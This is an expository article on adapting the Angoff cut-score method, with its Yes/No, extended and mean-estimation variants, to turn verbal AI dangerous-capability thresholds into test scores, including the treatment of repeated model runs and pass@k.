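# Angoff Item-Probability Judgments for a Borderline Dangerous AI Model

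## Cut scores, borderline candidates and AI capability thresholds

The Angoff method is a way to set the pass mark of an examination. A panel of experts estimates how likely a barely qualified candidate is to answer each question correctly, and the sum of those estimates is the pass mark. The psychometrician William Angoff described the method in 1971, and Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, counted it among the most commonly used methods of its kind.

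Companies that build large AI models face a similar problem. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, and have to decide what score is high enough to call for extra safeguards. Whether an Angoff panel could set that score is an open question.

### Standards and cut scores

An item is one scored question or task in a test. In a school exam, it is usually a question with a right answer. In a test of an AI model, it can be a job that takes several hours, such as getting from one machine to another inside a simulated company network. A judge is an expert on the panel who estimates how a candidate will do on each item. The borderline candidate is an imagined person who only just meets the standard behind the test and so deserves to pass. According to Ricker, judges are usually told to picture a hundred such people at once.

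The cut score is the test score that separates two categories, such as pass and fail. Ricker strictly distinguishes it from the standard, which is a policy decision about how much is enough, and which the cut score puts into operation. Suppose a licensing board decides that a new pharmacist must be able to fill common prescriptions safely without supervision. That requirement is the standard. It contains no number, and no statistics could prove it right, because it settles how much risk the public should bear and how many applicants the board will turn away. If the board then rules that a pass takes 68 marks out of 100, the 68 is the cut score. People confuse the two because boards seldom set one without the other. The usual name for procedures like Angoff's, "standard setting", adds to the confusion, because on Ricker's account they start only after somebody has established the standard.

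So a board can choose a foolish standard, or it can convert a sensible one into the wrong cut score. A panel of judges working item by item can help only with the conversion. The cut score is also valid only for one particular set of items. If the board replaces twenty easy questions with twenty hard ones, the same standard requires a lower cut score.

The procedure can be used for categories other than pass and fail. Ricker points out that a panel could set a mark for excellence by imagining "minimally excellent" candidates instead of minimally competent ones. By the same logic, judges could set a mark for an undesirable category, such as dangerousness, by imagining a candidate who is only just dangerous.

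### What a capability threshold does

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting the results, that many leading companies have committed to running such tests regularly. Companies publish the results in a "system card" or model report, a long document released with the model.

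The results feed into the developer's safety framework, its written policy on severe risks. All such frameworks include thresholds, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the main types. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of the harm, such as the limit aviation regulators set on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody has the historical data to estimate this risk reliably for AI. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. The brief presents it as a compromise, because capability is more closely tied to harm than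 computation is and easier to measure than risk, and finds that it is the most common type in the frameworks.

People use the term "capability threshold" a little loosely. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined it by abilities and adequate safeguards together, and warned respondents that other people mean the abilities alone.

Much can depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber ability, the higher of which is called Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company's rules require safeguards during the development of a model at that level, whatever the release plans, and call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that are strong enough.

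In Ricker's terms, the wording of a capability threshold is a standard, a policy decision about how much ability is too much. The corresponding test score is a cut score. The borderline candidate becomes the borderline model, an imagined AI system only just capable enough to count as dangerous in a stated scenario. The Frontier Model Forum brief covers the standard but not the cut score, and lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open questions.

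### From words to a number

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold called CB-1. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

Suppose that evaluators write 40 tasks drawn from that kind of work, and a model solves 23 of them. We can't tell from the threshold's wording alone whether that is significant help. Ten solved tasks might already be too many if all the tasks are harder than anything an amateur would need, while even a perfect 40 might mean little if they are textbook exercises. Someone has to compare the tasks with that wording and judge which score matches it.

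The other wordings in use are no easier to convert. Help Net Security reports that a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown software flaws, from minor to severe, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The other is to devise a new attack on a hardened target and carry it out, starting from nothing more than a general goal. The wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", but OpenAI has made the judgment for one model. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations and concluded that its model Astra meets the threshold. The wording can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework in August 2026. A new standard would need a new cut score even if every test item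 stayed the same.

A threshold does not have to be a score. For the skill of finding software vulnerabilities, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, mention a test score, a count of the flaws that a model finds from a given list, and a description such as "high-school level". They want a threshold to be convenient to measure and to correspond strongly to the threat, and they want experts who look at the results to agree easily on whether the model has exceeded it. They would therefore debate the threshold while the evaluation is still being designed. A dispute at that stage delays the work somewhat, but once the results are in, people are arguing about whether a particular finished and expensive model may go on sale.

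### How developers choose the number now

People who set AI capability thresholds often base them on human performance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* treats expertise as a bottleneck, which remains in place if an amateur using a model still performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks. The Forum states that this reasoning assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only as ability approaches expert level.

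Anyone can check a cut score based on human performance, but models have been exceeding these scores. Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, and calls a model's performance notable if it reaches 0.221, the average score of the human experts who took the test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the test's 322 questions to a pre-release OpenAI model, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert tested. Current models exceed the experts' average by so much that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. It also doesn't establish what score would meet the capability threshold as written, because an amateur might become dangerous with the help of a model that scores below or above that average.

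Another approach is to decide before testing how to interpret each range of scores. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and to disclose whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test. In their example, an imaginary developer has a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices (science undergraduates) score 60%. The developer registers beforehand that a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of that ability and calls for further testing.

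That rule is sensible, but it gives only a floor. The just-dangerous model presumably scores somewhere between 60% and 100%, and the rule doesn't locate it more precisely. Ricker recommends a similar "region of indecision" around the cut score in human examinations, and candidates who fall in it retake the test, but hers is one standard error of measurement wide. Here the undecided region covers two fifths of the scale, and the strongest models score within it. Developers do face this uncertainty. In 2025, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold of this kind, and released it with the stronger safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues are also clear that they are grading the reporting, so a developer could fully satisfy them with a badly chosen number if it explained the number openly.

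Some developers and testers preset a success rate. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security firm Irregular (called Pattern Labs when Gekker and colleagues worked there), sorts tasks by difficulty and plots the share of attempts that succeed at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which that curve falls through a rate chosen beforehand, such as 10%. In an invented example, a model succeeds on 95% of attempts at level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 8% at level 4. A 10% rule places the model just below level 4 and a 50% rule places it between levels 2 and 3, so the choice of rate changes the result by more than a level. Irregular acknowledges that the curve measures what the model can do, and that a separate threat analysis has to determine which level is worrying.

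Anthropic's system card also uses a preset threshold, calling a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks that test the design of an end-to-end process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, so only the second score would have passed a threshold of 0.85. Another test involves designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. Its lowest level of concern requires success on all ten pathogens by at least one method, and the model succeeded on one. Anthropic now doubts that this test is a good proxy for real biological success and plans to retire it.

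These marks do not settle whether the model crosses CB-1, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. It uses them to inform a case-by-case judgment. It writes that the model "may cross" the threshold, concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence, and applies the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic relies even more on judgment for its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns models that could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. It gave qualitative reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Part of the evidence came from specialists who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Of the three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk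 determination* (2026), an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the conclusion but objects to how much it depends on the subjective ratings of what may be fewer than ten people.

Better evidence for the number may eventually come from realistic simulations of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these with amateurs as participants to see which scores on the cheaper tests go with success in the simulation. Such studies take a lot of time and money, and when direct evidence is limited, the Forum falls back on expert judgment with a safety margin. There is no agreed way to do better. In a survey of 166 experts by Schuett and colleagues, most of those who answered wanted thresholds to be justified, but they reached no consensus on what should justify them.

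Demand for shared numbers is growing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and want common benchmarks based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other evaluations. Perplexity can be measured very precisely, but no value of it is dangerous in itself, so someone would still have to decide which number corresponds to a verbal description of danger.

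Expert judgment is therefore already part of the process, but it is unsystematic. It often comes late, after the results are known, and applies to a whole model at once. An Angoff panel would give its judgments earlier and task by task. For the 40 imaginary tasks, the judges would read the scenario, picture a model that gives an amateur just enough help to matter, and write down that model's chance of success on each task. If the chances added up to 17, a model that solved 23 would be above the threshold, and a critic who disagreed could point to the tasks where the panel's estimates looked wrong. This assumes that the judges have some idea what the imagined model would do. It is an open question whether experts can estimate a just-dangerous model's performance on each task, and whether the sum of their estimates would be a useful threshold.

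## How the Angoff method and its variants produce a cut score

Angoff proposed his method in a 1971 chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. The chapter, republished as the book *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984), dealt mainly with score scales, norms and the matching of scores across different forms of a test. Only two paragraphs in nearly a hundred pages concern cut scores, according to Plake and Cizek (2012), in *Setting Performance Standards*. The handbook's current edition, NCME's *Educational Measurement, Fifth Edition*, has a whole chapter on the subject.

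In the main text, Angoff asked for yes-or-no judgments. The judge keeps a "minimally acceptable person" in mind and writes a one for every item this person could answer correctly and a zero for every other item. The total is the pass mark. In a footnote, Angoff added what he called a slight variation, in which the judge states the probability that the person would answer each item correctly. Judges can do this by imagining many such people and estimating the proportion who would succeed. The sum of the probabilities is the pass mark. Angoff credited Ledyard Tucker, according to *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the American testing organisation ETS.

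The probability version in Angoff's footnote became better known than the yes-or-no version in his text. Ricker calls the probability version the "basic" Angoff method and remarks that many people take it for the original. In 1978 P. M. Nassif proposed yes-or-no judgments for teacher licensing tests, apparently unaware that Angoff had already done so.

Both versions can be used before anyone has taken the test. Angoff treated a later comparison with the number of people who actually passed as an optional check.

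### From ratings to a cut score

ETS divides the work into five steps: select the judges, define the borderline, train the judges, collect their judgments, and combine them.

The definition needs the most care. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, recommend that a separate committee describe each category in writing, and that the responsible policymakers approve the description before the panel meets. For a danger threshold, the description would be the threshold's wording and the scenario behind it. A vague description gives the judges too little to base their estimates on. A very detailed one won't fit every model that reaches the cut score, because classification depends on the total score, and candidates can reach the same total with different skills. If the description lists eight abilities of a just-dangerous model, some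 models will reach the cut score with only six of them.

During training, the judges practise on sample items and compare their reasons. The organisers must also decide whether to show them the correct answers. ETS warns that an item looks easier with the answer beside it, which pushes the cut score up, while judges without the answers may feel that they are being tested themselves. Its solution is to have the judges take the test first and give them the answers afterwards. In the same way, an expert who has just read the reference solution to a hacking exercise for an AI model may forget how long it takes to find and set the cut score too high, which would let dangerous models through.

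Each judge, working alone, then estimates the item success probability for every item, which is the chance that the borderline candidate succeeds on it. asinc.ca's *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014), a guide by a Canadian testing firm, warns that judges often rate the average or the exceptional candidate by mistake. Plake and Cizek stress that the question is how many borderline candidates *would* succeed, not how many *should*. The estimate has to allow for competent candidates who fail an item through nerves or a slip.

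*Enhancing standard setting* (Yeo and Samarasekera, 2025) describes a guide that helps judges at a Singapore medical school turn their impressions into numbers. Judges score each item for relevance, difficulty, and how often a doctor meets the condition. A hard item on a rare condition of little relevance gets 0 to 30%, and an easy item on a common and highly relevant one gets 70 to 100%. Experienced judges tended to keep to their own criteria, and the school is still validating the guide. The guide would also transfer badly to AI. Relevance is a fair clue to what a weak medical student knows because schools drill students in whatever could kill a patient, but a step's importance to building a weapon is no reason to expect a model to be good at it.

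The calculation is short. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that judge $j$ gives to item $i$, with $n$ items and $J$ judges. The cut score $C$ is

$$C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

The inner sum is one judge's own cut score, and the outer sum averages these over the panel. The asinc.ca guide gives an invented example in which six judges rate four items. The items' average ratings are 67%, 74%, 67% and 69%, so the borderline candidate's expected score is about 2.77 marks out of 4, and the pass mark is 69%.

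Adding the probabilities is legitimate because the expected total on a test equals the sum of the expected scores on its items, even if success on one item makes success on another more likely. This makes $C$ the typical score of a borderline candidate, so about half of all borderline candidates would fail, as ETS points out. In a test for danger, a just-dangerous model would have about an even chance of scoring below the threshold.

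Policymakers can correct for this. Cizek and colleagues note that a panel usually only recommends a cut score to a body with the authority to change it. ETS advises that body to adjust the cut score to reduce the more harmful kind of error. For airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. A developer who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm would set the working threshold somewhat below $C$, and should publish both.

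Besides the mean, ETS describes two ways to average the judges' cut scores. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, and the trimmed mean drops those scores before averaging. ETS advises organisers to tell the panel beforehand if they plan to trim, since the strictest and most lenient judges may otherwise suspect discrimination. On a panel about dangerous AI, these judges might well be the people who disagree most about the danger.

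### Several rounds

"Modified Angoff" can mean almost any change to the basic method. Most often it means that judges rate the items more than once and receive new information between rounds. This is meant to bring their estimates closer together and correct those based on a misunderstanding.

ETS recommends that the judges announce their estimates for an item and move on if these lie within about ten percentage points of one another. Otherwise, one judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and all the judges are then free to change their estimates. The asinc.ca guide allows a range of 30 points. In its example, only one item exceeds that range, with ratings from 45% to 85%, and after the discussion the two judges at the extremes move to 50% and 75%. The average for the item falls from 67.5% to 66.7%, which changes the pass mark for the whole test by only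 about a fifth of a percentage point.

The organisers can also show the judges data, such as the share of earlier candidates who solved each item or the share who would fail under the provisional cut score. ETS recommends this, usually after a first round without data. It argues that every judgment of what people should be able to do rests partly on what they can do. For example, nobody would require a pupil to run a mile in three minutes. However, the data describe all candidates, and the average candidate is rarely at the borderline.

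Extra rounds take time, and most discussion formats require all the judges to meet at once. Ricker raises the more serious concern that, if discussion and data produce the agreement, the final numbers may no longer reflect what the judges themselves believe. The benefit of discussion alone is also uncertain. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels and found that a second round without test data left the average error practically unchanged. But the simulated judges could only move one another's numbers up or down according to their influence, whereas a real judge can also tell the others that a task has a shortcut. Experiments with real panels are better evidence of how far discussion and data move estimates.

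### The Yes/No method

The Yes/No method revives Angoff's first idea. Each judge decides whether the borderline candidate would answer each item correctly and counts the yeses, and the panel averages the counts. Some panels add further rounds. Advocates of the method argue that it is easier to picture one person than a hundred, and to answer yes or no than to give a percentage.

Two comparisons of the Yes/No method with percentages had different results. *STANDARD-SETTING* (Impara and Plake, 1997) reports two studies in which both methods produced essentially equal cut scores and the judges found Yes/No more comfortable. Ricker adds that later rounds only fine-tuned the first estimates, and that Impara and Plake suspected individual errors were cancelling out across the panel. They also conceded that their panel had used percentages immediately before switching to Yes/No, so the earlier numbers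 may have guided the later answers.

Chinn and Hertz (2002) avoided that problem by using separate groups. According to Ricker, they used two forms of a test, with two groups of judges giving percentages and two others answering Yes/No. Their judges also found Yes/No easier. But the Yes/No cut scores changed more from round to round, and the performance data shown to the judges affected them far more. This is roughly what one would expect from such a coarse scale, because a judge who moves from 45% to 55% changes a percentage cut score by a tenth of a mark but a Yes/No cut score by a whole mark.

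Of the two results, Chinn and Hertz's is better evidence about stability, because their groups did not carry numbers over from one method to the other. Neither result shows whether the two methods would agree on a test of very different difficulty, and simple arithmetic suggests they often would not.

### Rounding on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a panel rates five hacking tasks for a borderline model. Each task starts from a fresh position, so failure on one doesn't block the next. The evaluators first set the tasks on an ordinary simulated network and then on a well-defended one. All numbers are invented, and the Yes/No columns assume that a judge answers yes when the chance of success is above one half.

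| Task | Ordinary network: probability | Ordinary network: Yes/No | Defended network: probability | Defended network: Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the software on a server | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Find a known flaw in it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gain access to the server | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reach a second machine | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Copy a marked file unnoticed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
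| **Cut score** | **3.4** | **4** | **1.05** | **0** |

The Yes/No method rounds every probability to 0 or 1, so each yes adds too much to the cut score and each no adds too little. On the ordinary network, the four yeses add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 too much and the single no adds 0.4 too little, so the cut score is 0.6 too high. On the defended network, every answer is no. With no yeses to offset them, the cut score is 0 instead of 1.05.

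The two methods agree when the excess from the yeses equals the loss from the noes. Impara and Plake's result must therefore depend on the mix of items, or on judges who use "yes" in a stricter or looser sense than "more likely than not". The methods can produce very different pass marks on an ordinary exam. In the four-item example from the asinc.ca guide, 23 of the 24 ratings are above 50% after the discussion, and the last is exactly 50%. If the judges turned those ratings into yeses, counting the tie as a yes, the pass mark would be 100% instead of 69%.

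Larger suites don't remove the bias. With eight tasks of each kind, 40 in all, the cut score on the ordinary network is 27.2 by percentages and 32 by Yes/No, so a model that solves 30 tasks counts as dangerous by percentages but safe by Yes/No. On the defended network the cut scores are 8.4 and 0, so Yes/No classifies every model as dangerous, even one that fails all 40 tasks. The Yes/No cut score falls closer to zero as a suite includes more hard tasks, which evaluators have good reason to write because strong models soon solve all the easy ones.

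Disagreement between judges reduces the bias. Suppose the judges' private estimates for each task on the defended network follow a bell curve around the true probability, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About 31% of them would then say yes to the first task, 16% to the second, 7% to the third and very few to the others, so the panel's average would be about 0.57. That is closer to 1.05, but for a bad reason, since the number now depends on how much the experts disagree as well as on what the model can do. If discussion halves the standard deviation, the average drops to about 0.18. Extra rounds, which are meant to increase agreement, would therefore make a Yes/No panel's threshold on hard tasks less accurate.

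Percentages also have a rounding problem in short suites, though a smaller one. A single run of five tasks gives a whole number of successes, so a cut score of 3.4 means at least four in practice. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, a borderline model achieves this 48% of the time, close to the even chance that ETS describes. On the defended network, a cut score of 1.05 requires at least two successes, which the borderline model achieves only 28% of the time, or 71% if the developer rounds the cut score down to one. When the tasks are few and hard, the developer has to choose the rounding rule as carefully as the panel chooses the probabilities, or average the model's score over many runs.

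The Yes/No method goes wrong by counting the answers as marks. The Bookmark method, which is common in American schools, also asks whether success is likely but converts the judgment differently. As Cizek and colleagues explain, the judges receive the items in order of difficulty and place a marker where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below 67%. The organisers then use a statistical model of how success depends on ability and difficulty to find the ability that gives a 67% chance at that point. They convert that ability to a test score rather than counting the items before the marker. In the simplest such model, the Rasch model, the ability is 0.708 units above the item's difficulty, because the natural logarithm of 0.67/0.33 is 0.708. Bookmark therefore needs difficulty estimates from real results, which a new suite of AI tasks lacks until models have attempted it.

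### Tasks scored in points

Evaluators may score a simulated attack by giving one point for getting into a network, another for reaching a second machine, and so on. The basic Angoff method can't handle these partial scores, because judges estimate only the chance of complete success.

Hambleton and Plake (1995) developed the extended Angoff method for tasks of this kind. In Ricker's account, their judges used a four-point scale to predict a minimally competent candidate's score on each dimension of an exercise. They also weighted each dimension and each exercise by importance, and the cut score is the weighted sum of the predictions. The judges were more confident in the ratings with weights than without, but confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, and the method requires several numbers for every task. It also usefully constrains the developer, because the weighted cut score is meaningful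 only if the model's own results carry the same weights.

Predicting scores in whole points brings back some of the rounding, because a judge who expects a borderline candidate to earn 1.6 points on average has to write down 2. In mean estimation, judges avoid this by estimating the average score of a group of borderline candidates, with decimals allowed. For an item scored right or wrong, that average is the probability of success, so mean estimation is the same as the basic Angoff method. One panel can therefore rate a suite that mixes these items with items worth several points and add up the results.

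Judges can estimate the borderline model's average score on a task from its chances at each stage. For example, an attack might have four stages worth a point each, and a model must complete each stage before attempting the next. A judge gives the borderline model an 80% chance of completing the first stage, then 70%, 50% and 30% for the others, each assuming that it completed the stage before. Its chance of completing at least one stage is 0.8, at least two 0.56, at least three 0.28, and all four 0.084. These add up to an expected score of about 1.72 points. If the task were instead worth one point, given only for completing all four stages, it would add just 0.084 to the cut score. Judging each stage separately takes more work, but it lets an expert on one stage see exactly where a colleague disagrees.

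Adding points lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another, a drawback that better estimates can't fix. ETS calls this compensatory scoring and contrasts it with conjunctive scoring, which requires candidates to pass each part separately. In its example, the cut scores are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, and a student who earns 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra passes under compensatory scoring but fails under conjunctive scoring. ETS considers compensation reasonable in many school subjects but not in a language test, where excellent reading doesn't make up for being unable to speak.

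Many dangerous projects resemble the language test. If an attacker needs help with both planning and laboratory work, a model that excels at planning but is useless for laboratory work may reach the total cut score without posing the danger that the scenario describes. The panel could instead set a cut score for each necessary part, but each part would then contain fewer items. ETS warns that shorter tests are less reliable and that the least reliable part can decide the outcome under conjunctive scoring.

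### Rating only part of the test

Rating hundreds of items in two rounds tires a panel. Ferdous and Plake (2005), in *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method*, looked for ways to reduce the number of items each judge considers. Their results suggest that half the items may be enough for an equivalent passing score, which would save the organisers money and reduce the judges' fatigue.

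A panel can save time by rating only half the items if that half is about as hard as the rest. Suppose the borderline model would solve 17 of the 40 tasks in an AI suite, with an average chance of 55% on 20 of them and 30% on the other 20. A panel that rates only the easier half and doubles the result gets a cut score of 22, while one that rates only the harder half gets 12. An exam board can use years of results to balance the halves, but the writers of a new AI suite have to guess which tasks are hard, even though the panel's ratings are partly meant to establish that.

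Ebel's method, a relative of Angoff's that ETS also describes, saves effort in another way. The judges sort the items into up to twelve groups by difficulty and importance, then estimate the percentage of items in each group that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. This could suit a bank of several hundred similar questions, but a developer would give up some openness because the method hides the item-by-item disagreements that make an Angoff panel easy to criticise.

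### Which variant suits which AI test

The basic method works unchanged for questions with one right answer, such as a multiple-choice test of virology, and a second round is practical if the panel rates a well-balanced subset of the questions. ETS adds that the probability for a multiple-choice item should ordinarily be no lower than the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options. If the borderline model could rule out two of the four, a judge should start from 50%. The Yes/No variant ignores guessing, so on 40 four-option questions that are all too hard for the borderline model, it gives a cut score of 0, although blind guessing would earn about 10.

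Mean estimation is the better choice for a multi-stage task with partial credit, because it keeps the fractions that both Yes/No and whole-point predictions discard. If the threat scenario needs every stage, the panel should add a separate requirement for those stages. Weights from the extended method make sense only if the judges can explain why one stage matters more to the danger than another.

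Long agentic tasks, in which a model works for hours with software tools and chooses its own steps, are the hardest case. The calculation still works for them, and ETS says that Angoff's method, unlike some others, can be used with tests that are not multiple-choice. But a suite may contain only a dozen such tasks, all different and many with a low chance of success. The Yes/No method would round those low probabilities to zero and lose most of the expected score, and rating only a subset would leave out tasks that nothing else in the suite represents. The panel should rate every task as a percentage, or as an average score where there is partial credit, and use the time saved by the short list to discuss them.

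Even then, small errors in the panel's estimates can change the cut score substantially when the probabilities are low. If a borderline model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each of 20 tasks, the correct cut score is 1. A panel that estimates 10% for each task sets it at 2, so an error of five percentage points per task doubles the threshold.

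## What a success probability means when the candidate is an AI model

When an Angoff judge writes 60% beside an exam question, the number fairly clearly means that 60 of the 100 borderline candidates the judge has in mind would answer correctly. The candidates are equally good overall but have learned different things, and each answers the question once, so the percentage describes variation between people.

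An AI model can attempt the same task a hundred times with no memory of its earlier attempts. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, and small differences can add up over a long task. If the model succeeds in 60 of the hundred attempts, the 60% describes variation between runs of a single model. The probability that "the borderline model" succeeds could refer to this variation or to variation between different borderline models. It also depends on how many runs the model gets, and experts who have had to imagine such a model have asked whether it must solve a task once or consistently.

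### Once, at least once or every time

On the simplest reading, the item success probability is the chance $p$ that one run succeeds. A more generous rule gives the model $k$ runs and asks for only one success. If the runs are independent, each fails with probability $1-p$ whatever happens in the others, so all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

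$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For a task with $p = 0.1$, allowing ten runs instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 0.10 to 0.65. On 20 such tasks, the borderline model's expected score rises from 2 to 13. If the panel rates single runs but the developer counts any success in ten, a model that is exactly borderline will appear to be far above the threshold. Irregular suggests reading off a model's level where 10% of attempts succeed, but a user who keeps trying at that level will more likely than not succeed within seven attempts.

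A strict rule counts a task only if all $k$ runs succeed, which has probability $p^k$. Even a model with a 90% chance of success per run succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

The percentage can also refer to a family of models, much as it refers to a group of people in an exam. A judge who answers 60% might mean that 60 of 100 equally capable models would solve the task, perhaps every time, and that the other 40 never would.

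The choice matters with real models too. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 25 tasks at a simulated bank, and each model attempted every task eight times. The models had to work with a simulated employee who approved payments and changed instructions.

| Model | Average tasks passed per run | Tasks passed at least once in 8 runs | Tasks passed in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.0 | 18 | 2 |
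| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.6 | 14 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 19 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.1 | 22 | 0 |

Grok ties for last on single runs but ranks first if one success is enough, while GPT-6.1 Sol ranks last by that measure and first if every run must succeed. If a panel had set a cut score of 12 for these tasks, all four models would fall short of it on single runs but exceed it if the developer counted any success in eight runs.

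The threat scenario should determine the rule for counting successes. An attacker guessing at a way into a server finds out at once whether an attempt worked and loses little by trying again, but someone following a laboratory protocol may learn only after weeks that it was wrong. Counting any success also assumes somebody can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit many answers within one run and gave credit if any was correct. Where the models received no feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. On a set of medical questions, models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

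Single runs are the better default for a panel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If the judges' probabilities already allowed for ten tries, such a calculation would count repeated attempts twice.

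### When runs are not independent

There is a good case for treating runs of one model on one task as independent. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) points out that such runs share no state and that the randomness in each is unrelated to the task. It also reports that, on tasks a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the first tool the model chose did not predict whether the run would succeed. Rupawalla adds the condition that the set-up must stay fixed.

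The formula gives wrong results when people apply it to an average pass rate. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42.5% of its runs on the 25 banking tasks. If it had a 42.5% chance on each task, it should have passed nearly all 25 at least once in eight runs and almost none every time. It passed 14 at least once and 5 every time, because its chance was close to zero on some tasks and close to one on others. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) documents the same mistake in code-writing tests of 16 models. Raising a model's average pass rate to the fifth power missed the measured result over five runs by about 34 percentage points. A statistical model that let the chance vary between problems missed by only 2.3 points, even when it estimated that variation from just two of the five runs.

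The remedy is to apply the formula to each problem with its own $p$ and then average the results, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does. An Angoff panel seems well placed for this, since it rates the tasks one at a time. But each rating may itself be an average over the different models that fit the panel's description. Suppose a judge gives a task 10%:

- If every borderline model succeeds in 10% of its runs, ten runs give 65%.
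- If half of the borderline models succeed in 20% of their runs and the other half never do, ten runs give 45%.
- If one borderline model in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, ten runs still give 10%.

On 20 such tasks, the single-run cut score is 2 in all three cases, but the expected scores over ten runs are 13, about 9 and 2. The formula gives the highest possible ten-run score, and any variation between borderline models lowers the expected score.

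Some model failures do persist across repeated attempts. All four models failed one of Rupawalla's single-turn tasks, in which the model gets no further instructions, in all 32 attempts. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the model read the record of money already drawn on a loan but left it out when calculating how much credit remained. On another task, the models charged the customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts.

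The wording of a task can have the same effect. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that a benchmark usually presents each question in a single hand-written form, although AI models are sensitive to superficial changes in phrasing. Every run on that question shares any advantage or disadvantage from its phrasing. A thousand runs would measure the model's chance of success on that wording precisely, but would provide little evidence of its chance on the same problem in an attacker's words.

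In an actual attack, one attempt can also affect the next. A model that learns its answer was wrong can use that information when it tries again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil later attempts. Independent runs, each on a fresh copy of the network, reproduce neither effect.

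*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that $n$ runs per problem do not determine the chance of at least one success in more than $n$ runs, however many problems the benchmark contains, without an assumption about how the success probabilities are spread. A task with no success in eight runs might have a success probability of zero or of 2% per run, and at 2% a persistent attacker who tried a hundred times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

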